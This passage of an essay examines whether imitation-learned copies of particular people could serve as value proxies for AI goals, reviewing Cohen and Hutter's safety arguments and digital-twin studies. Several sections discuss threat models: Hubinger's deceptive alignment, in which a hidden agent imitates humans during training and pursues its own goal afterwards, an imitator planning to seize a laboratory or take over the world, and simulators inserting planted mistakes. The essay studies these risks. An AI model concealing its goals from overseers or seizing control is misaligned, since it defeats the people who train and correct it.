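The main theorem is about events that the demonstrator would almost never cause. Let w be the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator, and let p be the probability that some bad event would happen within t steps if the demonstrator made every decision. As long as the true model stays among those the imitator keeps, the probability that the imitator causes the event has an upper limit. For very small p, this limit is close to

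t² s / (ln(1/p))³, where s = (number of possible actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The limit approaches zero as p does. The chance that the true model ever drops out is at most α/w, so α must be much smaller than w.

A guarantee of this kind is attractive for a value proxy because a rare catastrophic answer may matter more than a large average error. However, the limit falls very slowly as the demonstrator's chance of causing the event falls. With two possible actions, w = 0.01, α = 0.001 and t = 1,000, the limit drops below 1 only if that chance is less than about 1 in 10^700,000. The imitator may do far better than the theorem guarantees, as it did with the travel agent. The theorem shows that this kind of safety is possible in principle, but it would not give the designers a useful limit.

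It also rests on three assumptions. The true model must be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. Someone must choose α well without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for doing so. The world and the demonstrator must also respond to an action the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it, but a person who learned that a program had been making their decisions might well respond differently.

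For a copy in a hypothetical room, the greatest difficulty is again that the imitator relies on being able to ask for help. Its remaining models would differ most in their predictions in unfamiliar situations, and nobody would be available to tell it which prediction is right. The designers could make the copy decline to answer whenever it would have asked for help, but then it would be most likely to decline the new questions it was built to answer. It would also lose the person's rarer ideas, since a single model that gives an action a low probability is enough to make the copy less likely to take it.

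Letting living people answer creates another problem. Cohen discussed a similar plan online in 2019 with Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety. A fast imitator takes many more actions than any person can follow, so a person called in to help might review only the last hundred. Dai pointed out that even a perfect imitation would then act like someone with amnesia who has to work out from notes what they were doing, and Cohen agreed. Someone in that position could still write software, but would be poorly placed to spend centuries thinking about ethics.

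### What the shortest program would describe

Better records of a person would not help if the program that fits them best is not a model of that person. Christiano warned that the shortest program that fits the records might describe the whole universe.

A program that computes the whole universe could be shorter than one that describes a person's brain directly. Describing the brain takes about 86 billion bits even if each neuron needs only one. If the laws and starting conditions of the universe are simple and leave nothing to chance, a short program could compute everything that happens, including this brain. It would then only need to specify where to find the person's actions, and picking out one place among 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits. If the universe is partly random, the program also has to specify how the random events turned out, which could make it much longer.

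A commenter on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) suggests that the shortest program that outputs a terabyte of human behaviour might be a simulation of the universe with a pointer to the hard drive that holds the data. That program would predict the next file on the drive, possibly with perfect accuracy.

A simulation of the universe would still be useless as a value proxy, even though it can reproduce every recorded output yᵢ. It can do so without using the input xᵢ, because it computes for itself what the person saw. When the designers put it in the room, it might ignore the room and output whatever the person did next in real life. The designers would need a way to separate the person from the rest of the simulated world, and the simplicity rule doesn't provide one. The person's decisions may depend on what they had for lunch, so it is unclear where to draw the boundary.

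Christiano also worried that someone with far greater resources who was simulating the person could alter the person's surroundings and so control what the record contains. He thought the person might also realise that others were modelling them and change their behaviour to influence the model.

Christiano developed the worry about simulators in 2016. Intelligent beings elsewhere might broadcast imitations of many worlds, hoping that some predictor would use their broadcast to explain its data. Once it did, they could insert well-timed "mistakes" that served their own interests. He considers this possible but not necessarily likely.

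Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that such a program would be needlessly complicated. To choose which world to broadcast, the beings would have to use some distribution of worlds worth exploiting, and a predictor could sample from that distribution directly, without the beings. Including the beings also doesn't make the data easier to locate, since they too have to specify the right place in the right world.

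This reply is convincing against the scheming beings, especially under Christiano's original rule, which would reject a rival that was longer by a single bit. But the explanation that Cohen and Hutter expect a predictor to prefer is again the simulated world with an arrow, because it describes how the Earth works and then where on Earth the data come from. It predicts well what someone will do at their own desk, but it doesn't specify how to place that person in a different room.

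### A planner with the wrong goal

David Krueger worries that a program trained to imitate a person might learn to plan toward a different goal from the person's, which could be dangerous. People make decisions partly by planning, so a program that imitates them well should learn some planning process of its own, but it is unlikely to learn exactly the right one.

For example, a person may plan only a few decades ahead, or may stop caring about further gains past some point. The imitator might learn to plan without these limits, because "plan to achieve X" takes less information to describe than "plan to achieve X within these limits". Krueger later explained that he was mainly worried about planners better than any human, which he thought most simplicity rules would favour.

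Whether the records would correct the imitator depends on how often they show the person's limits. Suppose describing the person's planning horizon takes 20 extra bits, and each decision where the horizon matters favours the accurate model by about 1.6 bits, as in the earlier example of a flawed model. Thirteen such decisions are then enough to outweigh the longer description. Choosing lunch reveals almost nothing about a person's horizon. Saving for retirement or writing a will reveals more, but a short record may contain few such decisions. In the quiet room, where the person is judging the entire future, the horizon may be the most important thing about them.

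Krueger was unsure how much his argument mattered. He listed several replies to it, including that small mistakes may be harmless and that engineers could choose types of model that don't plan. He also noted that people may act on information the imitator doesn't have, which would make its solution look very different from theirs.

Cohen answered in 2019 that the evidence would quickly rule out dangerous planners, because a superhuman planner would try to take over the world to achieve nearly any goal, and the person in the records never does. Krueger called this "a very good argument", but he imagined that a neural network might learn about planning in general before it learned the human limits, leaving a period when it would be dangerous.

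Cohen and Hutter add that a predictor has to account for the whole dataset. A model that acted like a human in most contexts and like a perfect optimiser in a few would be oddly complicated. If a small change would turn the wrong planner into a better predictor, they expect training to make that change.

Their reply works best against extreme errors. A model that wrongly gave the person a desire to rule the world would mispredict what they do on an ordinary day. But a model that gave them a planning horizon of eighty years instead of fifty, or slightly less concern for strangers, might predict nearly every recorded action correctly. Cohen accepted that a model with human-like planning and a slightly wrong goal could fit many observations. He was asking whether such a model would be dangerous, and he reasonably thought it would not be. However, a powerful AI that took its values from that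 model could still produce a future the original person would reject.

Mindermann and Armstrong's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a related difficulty, which is that the same behaviour can come from different combinations of goals and irrational ways of pursuing them. A preference for simplicity isn't enough to identify the right combination. An accurate imitator doesn't need to separate the person's goals from their irrationality, because it copies their mistakes too. This is one reason to ask a copy for its considered judgement instead of having an AI infer the person's values from their behaviour. The advantage disappears if the imitator has learned a goal and a planning method that match the person's behaviour only in recorded situations.

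Another proposal in the comments on Krueger's post is to train the imitator against a discriminator, a second program meant to distinguish the imitator's actions from the person's. If the imitator planned to seize the laboratory, the discriminator should flag this as something the person would never do. Krueger doubted that an ideal discriminator would be available in practice. A discriminator would also have trouble judging behaviour in the quiet room, since it has no examples of what the person does there.

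### Whether a safe imitator is a faithful one

Cohen and Hutter's main argument for safety is that an advanced imitator should imitate humans well. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and allowed everyone to die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human.

However, a program could meet this standard by imitating anyone. If it gave the average citizen's opinion on every moral question, it would probably do no harm, but it would be useless as a stand-in for a particular person.

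Under indirect normativity, even an imitator that does nothing violent can also be dangerous, because a much more capable AI acts on its answer. Cohen and Hutter consider competent long-term planners dangerous and want regulators to treat them differently from imitators. A well-meaning imitator could misjudge how to weigh freedom against comfort and pass that error to such a planner.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires an inner process that decides what to think about, and that this process might try to take over the world in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that the process's choices have never had visible effects outside the computation, so it has no reason to model such effects. That seems right, but those choices could still affect how accurately the program imitates the person. Training rewards attention to whatever improves predictions on the records,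 so the program may neglect a part of the person that rarely affects the records, such as how they would approach a moral question for which they had no precedent.

Yudkowsky later argued that a program able to simulate human reasoning about means and ends must have that ability itself, and could use it for its own purposes. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. They also note that the human reasoning in the records is often a bit lazy. But a value proxy is supposed to reason much more carefully than the person usually does, and the records contain few examples of such careful reasoning.

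The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that comes to treat its own recent actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter point out that it would be imitating a human author, and no human author can write a plan that would really work. They also think the problem is unlikely to arise unless the opening text sets up such a story. But a description of Christiano's room comes close to doing so. In human writing, a person alone with an unlimited computer, deciding what an AI should value, appears almost only in fiction and essays about AI. A model trained on such writing might give the answer an author would write for a character. That answer could be wise and moving but still differ from what the original person would have concluded.

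The last argument comes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others on deceptive alignment. A hidden agent inside the model might imitate the person during training so that the engineers leave it alone, then pursue its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such an agent would form the necessary beliefs about training and deployment. They also argue that training would gradually remove it. During training, the agent would only approve the output of the part that simulates the person, and a component that always approves could do that just as well. They compare this to a network that learns to identify the subjects of images and the artists in audio files. If engineers stop training it on audio, it will gradually lose the ability to identify artists as its parameters adapt to images. Cohen and Hutter don't claim this argument is conclusive, since it depends on how engineers design the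 network.

If the argument works, it also implies that training can erode parts of the model's imitation of the person. A model might at first be able to reproduce how this person would behave with great power, perhaps from its general knowledge of people. Records of ordinary life would never require that ability, so continued training on them could erode it, just as it would erode a hidden agent.

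### How much the records have to contain

Wei Dai also objected in the 2019 discussion that an imitation accurate enough to be safe is hard to find, because far fewer programs would behave like a particular person than would count as generally intelligent. Finding one of those few takes large amounts of expensive data about that person. A safe imitation would need to capture people's values well, while a dangerous AI could get by with a rough model of people.

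Cohen replied that an AI capable of taking over the world would also have to understand people and predict how they would react to many possible plans. An imitator only has to model people in the scenarios they will actually encounter. This is a reasonable defence of imitators that do office work, because engineers can record people doing it, but it doesn't extend to a value proxy, because nobody can record a person in the scenario the proxy would face.

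An invented example gives a sense of the amounts involved. Suppose that it takes a million bits to describe how a person differs from the average, roughly the information in 20,000 words of plain text stored without compression. The person makes a series of choices between two options. They take a certain option 90% of the time, and a model of the average person expects them to take it 80% of the time. Each choice then provides on average

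0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.053 bits

of evidence for the personal model over the average one. Collecting a million bits would take about 19 million choices. At one choice a minute for 16 hours a day, that is 54 years of recording.

Choices that reveal more about a person would provide evidence much faster, so a long interview about someone's deepest commitments may be more useful than a year of footage of them shopping. Engineers can also pool data from many people. Cohen suggested labelling each record with the household it came from, so that the imitator could learn from everyone and still respond as one household when given its label. This would greatly reduce the data needed from each person, but it would also make the copy more like other people, especially on subjects the original had never discussed.

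## How closely today's models match particular people

Several research groups have built learned models of real people and compared the models' answers with the people's own. They usually give a record of one person to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, and tell it to answer as that person would. Many researchers call the result a digital twin.

Almost all of these comparisons use questionnaires and simple games, so they measure the gap between copy and original in ordinary life rather than the copying error in the proxy situation. Still, if a model wrongly predicts someone's answers to an ordinary survey, designers have little reason to trust it in stranger circumstances.

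### Models built from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 U.S. adults by voice for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories and their views on subjects such as race and politics. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model that person's transcript and asked it questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running U.S. survey of social attitudes.

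The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later and matched their own earlier answers only about 80% of the time. People change their minds, misread questions, or choose almost at random between answers they like equally. A model can't fairly be expected to predict answers that the person would not repeat, so the researchers compared the model's accuracy with this retest rate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 results, the model matched the participants' answers about 85% as often as the participants matched their own, so its actual rate of agreement was lower than 85%. Models that received only demographic facts, such as age and race, reached about 70% on the same measure.

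Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5. They also added a version that combines the interview with the person's answers to other survey questions.

| | Same answer for everyone | Demographics only | Interview and survey | The person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSS, share of answers matched | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality traits, average error on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
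| Games for money, average error on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

On the GSS, the ratio for the combined version is 72.8/79.5, or 92%. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone, without any knowledge of individuals, already gives a ratio of 59.3/79.5, or 75%, so the 92% makes the model seem closer to a perfect copy than it is. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% each version closes. The combined version closes 67%, the interview alone 50%, and demographics about 5%.

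The ratio can also exceed 100%. Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" nine times out of ten, at random. Two of their answers agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A perfect copy with the same 90% chance of saying "yes" therefore matches them 82% of the time and scores 100%. A model that always says "yes" matches them 90% of the time and scores 110%, even though its probability of saying "yes" differs from theirs by 0.1. A model can therefore raise its score by always predicting a person's usual answer, even if it doesn't reproduce the person's uncertainty.

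The interviews clearly helped with the GSS, and the researchers looked into why. They had already removed 27 questions that closely resembled interview questions, but the transcripts still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being in school, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so most of the benefit seems to come from broad facts about a person that come up repeatedly. A value proxy would also need finer details, such as how the person weighs two principles when they conflict.

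*Identity from the Outside* calls the 2024 result the strongest evidence of its kind but notes that the test was narrow. The researchers compared recorded answers, and did not test the model in live conversation, ask close friends to judge it, or follow the person over a long period. Several of the researchers now have stakes in companies that simulate people with AI, although they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.

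### Average people and particular people

A model can match a population's overall answers without any information about the individuals in it. As an example with invented figures, suppose five people rate, from 1 to 7, how much the present generation should sacrifice for future ones, and three models predict their ratings.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eli | Average | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
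| The people | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | | |
| Shuffled model | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Average model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | none |
| Shifted model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.83 | 1 |

Accuracy here is 1 − (average error / 6), where 6 is the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. Correlation measures whether the model gives higher answers for the people who gave higher ones themselves.

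The shuffled model matches the average and spread of the answers exactly, and the distance d between the two pooled distributions is 0. But it assigns the answers to the wrong people, and its correlation is 0. The shifted model gets the average wrong but ranks everyone perfectly. The average model doesn't distinguish between people, yet its accuracy is only slightly below the shifted model's.

A value proxy has to match one person, even on questions unlike those used to build it. The shifted model might rank these five people perfectly because they had all already answered similar questions about future generations. That ranking would not show that the model could predict their views on animal suffering.

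Many impressive results concern only populations. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a model whose predicted distributions were an average distance of 0.047 from the real ones on new questions, using the same distance d. The researchers did not train it on interviews or records of individuals, which it does not need to predict how many people in a country hold an opinion. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), which is critical of such simulations, describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with human participants' ratings. This shows that the model could predict which acts people generally consider worse, such as harming someone compared with yelling at a server, but not that it could predict where one particular person departs from the common view. A designer who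 chose that person for their moral judgement would care most about those departures.

### Asking the same people new questions

The largest public test of individual prediction uses data from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,058 U.S. adults 500 questions on subjects including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Each person spent nearly two and a half hours answering, spread over several weeks. The researchers held back the answers to 88 questions, and a language model predicted them from each person's other answers.

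The twins' average accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 81.7% when the people themselves were retested. The twins therefore reached about 88% of the retest rate, but random guessing scored 59.2%, which is 72% of that rate.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used these data to separate population accuracy from individual accuracy in 12 experiments. In one, participants chose between a safe option and a risky one, and more preferred the risky one when the description emphasised losses instead of gains. The change in wording moved people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the effect well. But the twins essentially could not predict who would be above or below average among people who saw the same wording (the correlation was 0.003), which makes them a real example of the shuffled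 model.

Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins' average effect went in the opposite direction from people's.

Noise in people's answers explains part of the low correlation. If people's answers to the same question two weeks apart correlated at only 0.5, a perfect copy would also score about 0.5. But noise alone is unlikely to explain a median so close to zero. Many of these experiments also had no obvious connection to the personal information the twins received, which makes them a hard test. A value proxy would face the same difficulty, because its designers can't know which facts about a person will bear on future questions.

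Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects including privacy, politics, storytelling and hiring by algorithm. The researchers compared the full twins with versions of the model given less information.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the people |
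|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the twins hundreds of a person's own answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over giving them demographics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation did improve, to 0.197, so the answers helped the twins capture some of the differences between people. But a correlation of that size accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

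The twins also varied less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of the same language model with no personal information (a difference of 0.175 on a scale of 0 to 1) than to those of the person it was imitating (0.252). This is a serious problem for a value proxy, because if a copy falls back on the language model's usual answers whenever the person's record gives little guidance, designers who ask it new moral questions would get the language model's values with a few of the person's traits added.

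*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) examined a related problem, predicting personality from what people write, and found that many models' predictions stayed close to the population average, with GPT-4 a partial exception. Low average error can hide this, because most people are fairly close to average. Someone whom designers trusted to settle an AI's values would probably be unusual in the ways that mattered, and a model that predicts average answers would be least accurate for such a person.

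Park and colleagues' newer results are more encouraging. On the General Social Survey (GSS), their combined version matched the person's answers 73% of the time and matched a generic simulation, given no personal information, 64% of the time. A version given only demographics matched the person 61% of the time and the generic simulation 75% of the time. Rich information thus made the simulation more like the person than like the generic simulation, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found.

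A better language model may be part of the reason. Peng and colleagues tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro but not Opus 5.5, and their highest average correlation was 0.232. The questions also differed, since the GSS asks about religion, family, politics and work, which the interviews covered at length, while many of the newer studies were about things the participants had never discussed. Park and colleagues' study suggests that the subject of the question matters a great deal. With the same people, interviews and language model, the extra information that helped on the GSS did not help on the money games.

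Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the GSS questions it would have to predict. It reached 75.2% on people who were not in its training data, the best result in the study. This method needs other people's answers to the same question, so designers could not use it for a question that only the copy will ever consider.

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that specifies which of a person's survey answers contribute to each prediction their digital twin makes, and in which direction. Someone checking the twin's answer to a moral question could then see whether it came from what the person had said about morality or from their age and education.

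### Centaur

Centaur is a model of human behaviour in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, and *Nature* published the work in 2025. They made the model by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

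This training improved predictions for people and experiments that were not in the training data. Centaur's developers claim that it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". The model learns how people tend to choose, and can adapt to an individual only through the choices in its prompt, so even if the claim were true, Centaur would not be a copy of anyone. To imitate a particular person, it would need a detailed record of them, as any other language model would.

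Peng and colleagues built twins on Centaur, a model trained on millions of human choices, but these did worse on new questions about particular people than twins built on GPT. They note that the cause may have been the older Llama model underneath Centaur, or the format of their questions.

Critics also dispute what Centaur's successes show. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that two systems can produce the same outputs by different processes, so matching human results does not show that a system works as people do. Someone who only wants to predict choices in familiar experiments can ignore this objection, but it matters to the designers of a value proxy, because a shared mechanism would be their best reason to trust the copy in an unfamiliar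 situation.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on both predicting human choices and generating behaviour. The second task is closer to what a value proxy would do. It also lets a model's errors build up, because the person's real choices no longer correct it. The researchers did not think Centaur was ready to replace human participants.

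*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested Centaur and four other language models on an alchemy game in which players choose their own goals while learning. Centaur performed worse than people during learning. Its median score was also lower on problems unlike the earlier ones, although the overall distribution of those scores did not differ significantly from people's. A person reflecting for centuries would also have to decide what to work on next, so this task resembles that reflection more than a questionnaire does.

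### Moral and political questions and real money

Some of the twins' largest errors were on moral and political questions. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them to prevent a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. About 45% of the people supported increased deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them.

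The vaccine question is hard to judge by the first section's standard, which allows a copy to differ from the original in ways the original would endorse. Anyone certain to catch the flu would be safer with the vaccine, so the twins may have given the better answer, and some people might agree after thinking it over. But the twins did not reflect as those people would, and probably gave that answer because the underlying language model favours medical treatment. A copy that corrects someone's mistakes in this way could also replace their considered values with the model's, and no one could tell from its answers alone which had happened.

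Peng and colleagues found that correlations were lower than average on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. Compared with the answers of their human counterparts, the twins' answers showed more trust in people, more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring. A bias in favour of technology would be a particular problem in a copy used to decide what a powerful AI should do.

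These biases may be shrinking. When Park and colleagues examined 92 GSS questions related to political ideology, their combined version had almost no overall lean toward liberal or conservative answers. But a model can be balanced on average and still be wrong about individuals. Wang and colleagues tested the twins on how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, a question that should have favoured the twins because a person's party is directly relevant to it. Across this test and the Twin-2K-500 experiments, newer models and richer information improved some measures, but researchers still could not reliably replace human answers with predictions.

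Since twins depend heavily on the underlying language model, that model's moral choices also matter. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked language models which patient in a pair should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When the researchers reversed the order of the patients, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preference in 5 of 14 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Several models never chose to flip a coin, an option meant for cases where neither patient has the stronger claim. The researchers worry that such models are decisive where people would hesitate. These are older models, but the tendency would matter in a copy of someone who often declines to decide.

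In these studies, only Park and colleagues' money games involved choices with real consequences. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with another. Participants could earn up to $10 in bonuses, depending on their choices. As the earlier table shows, the simulations did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone, even with both an interview and survey answers. The extra information reduced the correlation with people's choices from 0.56 with demographics alone to between 0.45 and 0.50. Participants' own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.90, so the simulations' errors were not due to people choosing at random. The simulations' choices tended to be closer than the participants' to the ones that would earn the most money.

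Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people say they value but not how they act on those values when money is involved. A defender of indirect normativity could answer that the designers want the person's considered values, not their behaviour in a game. That is fair if people describe their values accurately. But some of what makes a person trustworthy may show only when treating others well requires a sacrifice, and a copy built from interviews could miss it. The games are also weak evidence, since someone's choice about a few dollars may reveal little about how they would decide the future of humanity.

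## Whose interests the copy serves once it knows it is a copy

Even if the designers solved every problem described so far and made a copy without any error, the copy would still know that it is a copy and that someone else may be living the life it remembers. The original never had to consider either fact, and learning them can change what a person wants, even if their character and principles stay the same.

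An indexical preference is one whose object depends on who holds it. If two people each say "I want my old age to be comfortable", they want different things. Suppose the original is called Ruth. When she wants good things for "me", she wants them for Ruth. Her copy has a wish in the same words, but it is about the copy.

A commenter on Wei Dai's essay *Where do selfish values come from?* compares a person's idea of "me" to a file offset, a number that gives the position of some data. If someone moves the number to a computer with different files, it refers to different data, even though every digit is correct.

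### One formula, two rankings

Suppose that Ruth is only slightly selfish and ranks possible futures by

score = 0.05 × (my welfare) + 0.95 × (average welfare of everyone else).

The copy uses the same formula. In the invented figures below, welfare runs from 0 to 100. In outcome P, the AI looks after Ruth well and neglects the copy. In outcome Q, it does the reverse, and everyone else is slightly worse off. Ruth and the copy are each one person among billions, so neither noticeably affects the average.

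| | Ruth's welfare | Copy's welfare | Everyone else | Ruth's score | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome P | 80 | 20 | 60 | 61.00 | 58.00 |
| Outcome Q | 20 | 80 | 59 | 57.05 | 60.05 |

Ruth prefers P and the copy prefers Q. The difference is entirely a situation effect, with no copying error, because Ruth would also choose Q if she woke up in the copy's position. The change also fails the test of whether the original would accept it after seeing how it arose, since the copy is looking after a different person and has not discovered anything about ethics that Ruth had missed.

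A weight of 5% can do a lot of harm. The copy's gain of 60 points adds 3 to its score, so it would accept an average loss of up to 3/0.95, or about 3.2 points, for the rest of humanity. This result depends on weighing one person's welfare against an average. If Ruth instead added up everyone's welfare and counted her own a thousand times as heavily as a stranger's, then in a world of eight billion people her copy would accept an average loss of only 0.0000075 points. Ruth's daily life would give little evidence of which formula better describes her values, because her own comfort never competes with the welfare of all humanity.

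Designers could choose people whose concerns are mostly impartial, such as someone who has made large sacrifices for strangers over many years. With the first formula, the copy would rank P above Q if its weight on "me" were below 1/61, or about 1.6%. Choosing such people would help, and it is probably the easiest precaution available. But the designers would be relying on how the person behaved in ordinary life, when they had a home and a secure place among other people, and they may have been generous partly because they felt safe.

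Some preferences about family also change. Suppose Ruth has a daughter, Ella. The copy remembers raising Ella and still wants her to be happy, because that wish is about Ella herself. But Ruth also wants to be the one Ella visits on Sundays. The copy wants Ella to visit it, and Ella may not want two mothers. After decades among other copies of Ruth, the copy may also come to think of them as family.

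A learned model might show none of this. Its makers would train it on what Ruth said before anyone had copied her, so it might go on talking about "my daughter" and "my pension" as if nothing had happened. This could even make its answers better for Ruth, but only because a copying error happened to cancel the situation effect, as Copy B's error nearly did in the first section.

### Dai's objection

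Dai describes a person who is about to be copied, after which one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist cares about both future people and wants the chooser to pick the 2 units, but an egoistic chooser will then take the 1 unit. An egoist who foresaw this would want to become some other kind of agent before being copied.

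Dai has raised the same problem for idealised people, including those whose conclusions might define an AI's goal. An idealised person may selfishly favour their idealised self over the living person the AI was meant to help. The objection applies only if some selfishness remains after long reflection, which is hard to predict.

*Where do selfish values come from?* explains why. An agent could be selfish because its goal contains a detailed, fixed description of one individual. If Ruth's mind worked this way, her copy would go on serving Ruth. But nobody is born with such a description in their brain, so Dai thinks that people's selfishness, if it is real, began in some other way. Perhaps people value their own experiences, whatever those turn out to be. Or perhaps they start by caring about everyone and, with each thing they observe, stop caring about anyone who has not observed the same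 thing. Under either account, the copy's loyalty would move away from Ruth as soon as it saw that it was in an unfamiliar room.

The copy might then spend centuries deciding what to do about its selfishness. According to Dai, an AI whose values changed with its observations would want to freeze its current values. A human might decide instead that letting observations change their values was a mistake and try to undo it. If Ruth's copy froze its values in the room, it would keep favouring itself. It could instead restore the values it had just before the scan, when it cared about both of the people Ruth would become. If it restored the values it had before its first observation, it would no longer be selfish at all. Dai draws no conclusion about which is right, and the question remains unsettled in philosophy, so a designer can't count on reflection to remove the copy's selfishness.

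Another precaution is for Ruth to commit herself before the scan, when she wants her future copy to be fair to both people. She can't rewrite her own goals, but she can promise to judge as if she were still the woman who walked into the laboratory. The copy will remember making that promise, but whether it feels bound by it depends partly on whether it thinks it is the person who promised.

### What the copy believes about who it is

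Philosophers disagree about whether a copy of a person is that person. The copy will act on what it believes about this, so the designers of a value proxy don't need to know who is right.

The philosopher Derek Parfit considered cases of fission, in which one person splits into two. Each of the two would count as the original if the other did not exist. But they cannot both be identical to the original, because they would then be identical to each other, and they are two people. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, describe Parfit's conclusion that what matters in survival is "Relation R", a psychological connection with the right kind of cause, rather than identity. One person can have this relation with two future people at once.

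This gives Ruth a reason to care about her copy before she makes it, but it gives the copy less reason to care about Ruth. The relation connects an earlier person with later ones. The copy and the living Ruth are both later stages of the woman who agreed to the scan, and neither is a later stage of the other. A copy persuaded by Parfit could think Ruth was right to provide for it and still feel no special duty to provide for her.

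Another philosopher, Robert Nozick, held that a later person can be the original only if they continue the original's life more closely than anyone else does, and closely enough. If two people tie, he thought, the original most plausibly no longer exists. A copy that agreed with Nozick would need to know what had happened to Ruth to decide whether it was Ruth. If the scan had destroyed her brain, as scanning with an electron microscope would, the copy would have no rival and could reasonably think of itself as Ruth. If Ruth had survived with her body and her friends, she would probably continue her earlier life more closely than the copy did. If the designers ran ten identical copies after Ruth's death, the copies would tie, so whether a copy thought of itself as Ruth could depend on how many copies were running.

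Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, rejects the common view that an upload is merely a copy if the original survives. Its defenders often say that "you" would still be looking out of your old eyes after the procedure. Wiley replies that calling only the biological person "you" assumes the conclusion. He also argues that a continuous experience of being in one place cannot settle the question. Parents carry sleeping children between rooms, and a virtual-reality headset can instantly change someone's apparent location, yet nobody thinks a new person has replaced the old one. He compares uploading to cell division, which produces two cells with the same ancestry, neither of which is the original.

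This complicates the promise Ruth made before the scan. If the copy agrees with Wiley, it has as much reason as Ruth to think it made the promise, and should feel bound by it. But it also has as much reason to think it bought Ruth's house and married her husband. A copy that thinks of itself as a new person would not claim the house, but it could say that somebody else made the promise. The designers want the copy to inherit Ruth's obligations without her claims, and neither belief supports that combination.

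A small change to the formula shows how much the copy's belief matters. Let b be the share of its self-concern that the copy gives to Ruth, keeping 1 − b for itself. In the example above, P's score minus Q's is then

0.05 × 60 × (2b − 1) + 0.95 = 6b − 2.05,

which is positive when b is above about 0.34. A copy that thought of Ruth and itself as equally "me" would have b = 0.5 and would choose P, as Ruth would. It would not have to think of Ruth as its only self.

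The same calculation works for a copy that does not know whether it is Ruth or the copy, with b as the probability it gives to being Ruth. Designers might therefore try to keep it in doubt. That would be hard in Christiano's quiet room, which has a computer with unlimited memory, something no living person has. Keeping the copy in doubt would also mean deceiving the person whose honest judgement the designers wanted.

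### What people think about copies

Several psychologists have asked people about cases like these. In *Personal identity and persisting as many*, Weaver and Turri (2018) tested whether people's concept of a person limits one person to one place at a time, as philosophers commonly assume. In a series of studies, participants consistently judged that the same person existed in two places at once.

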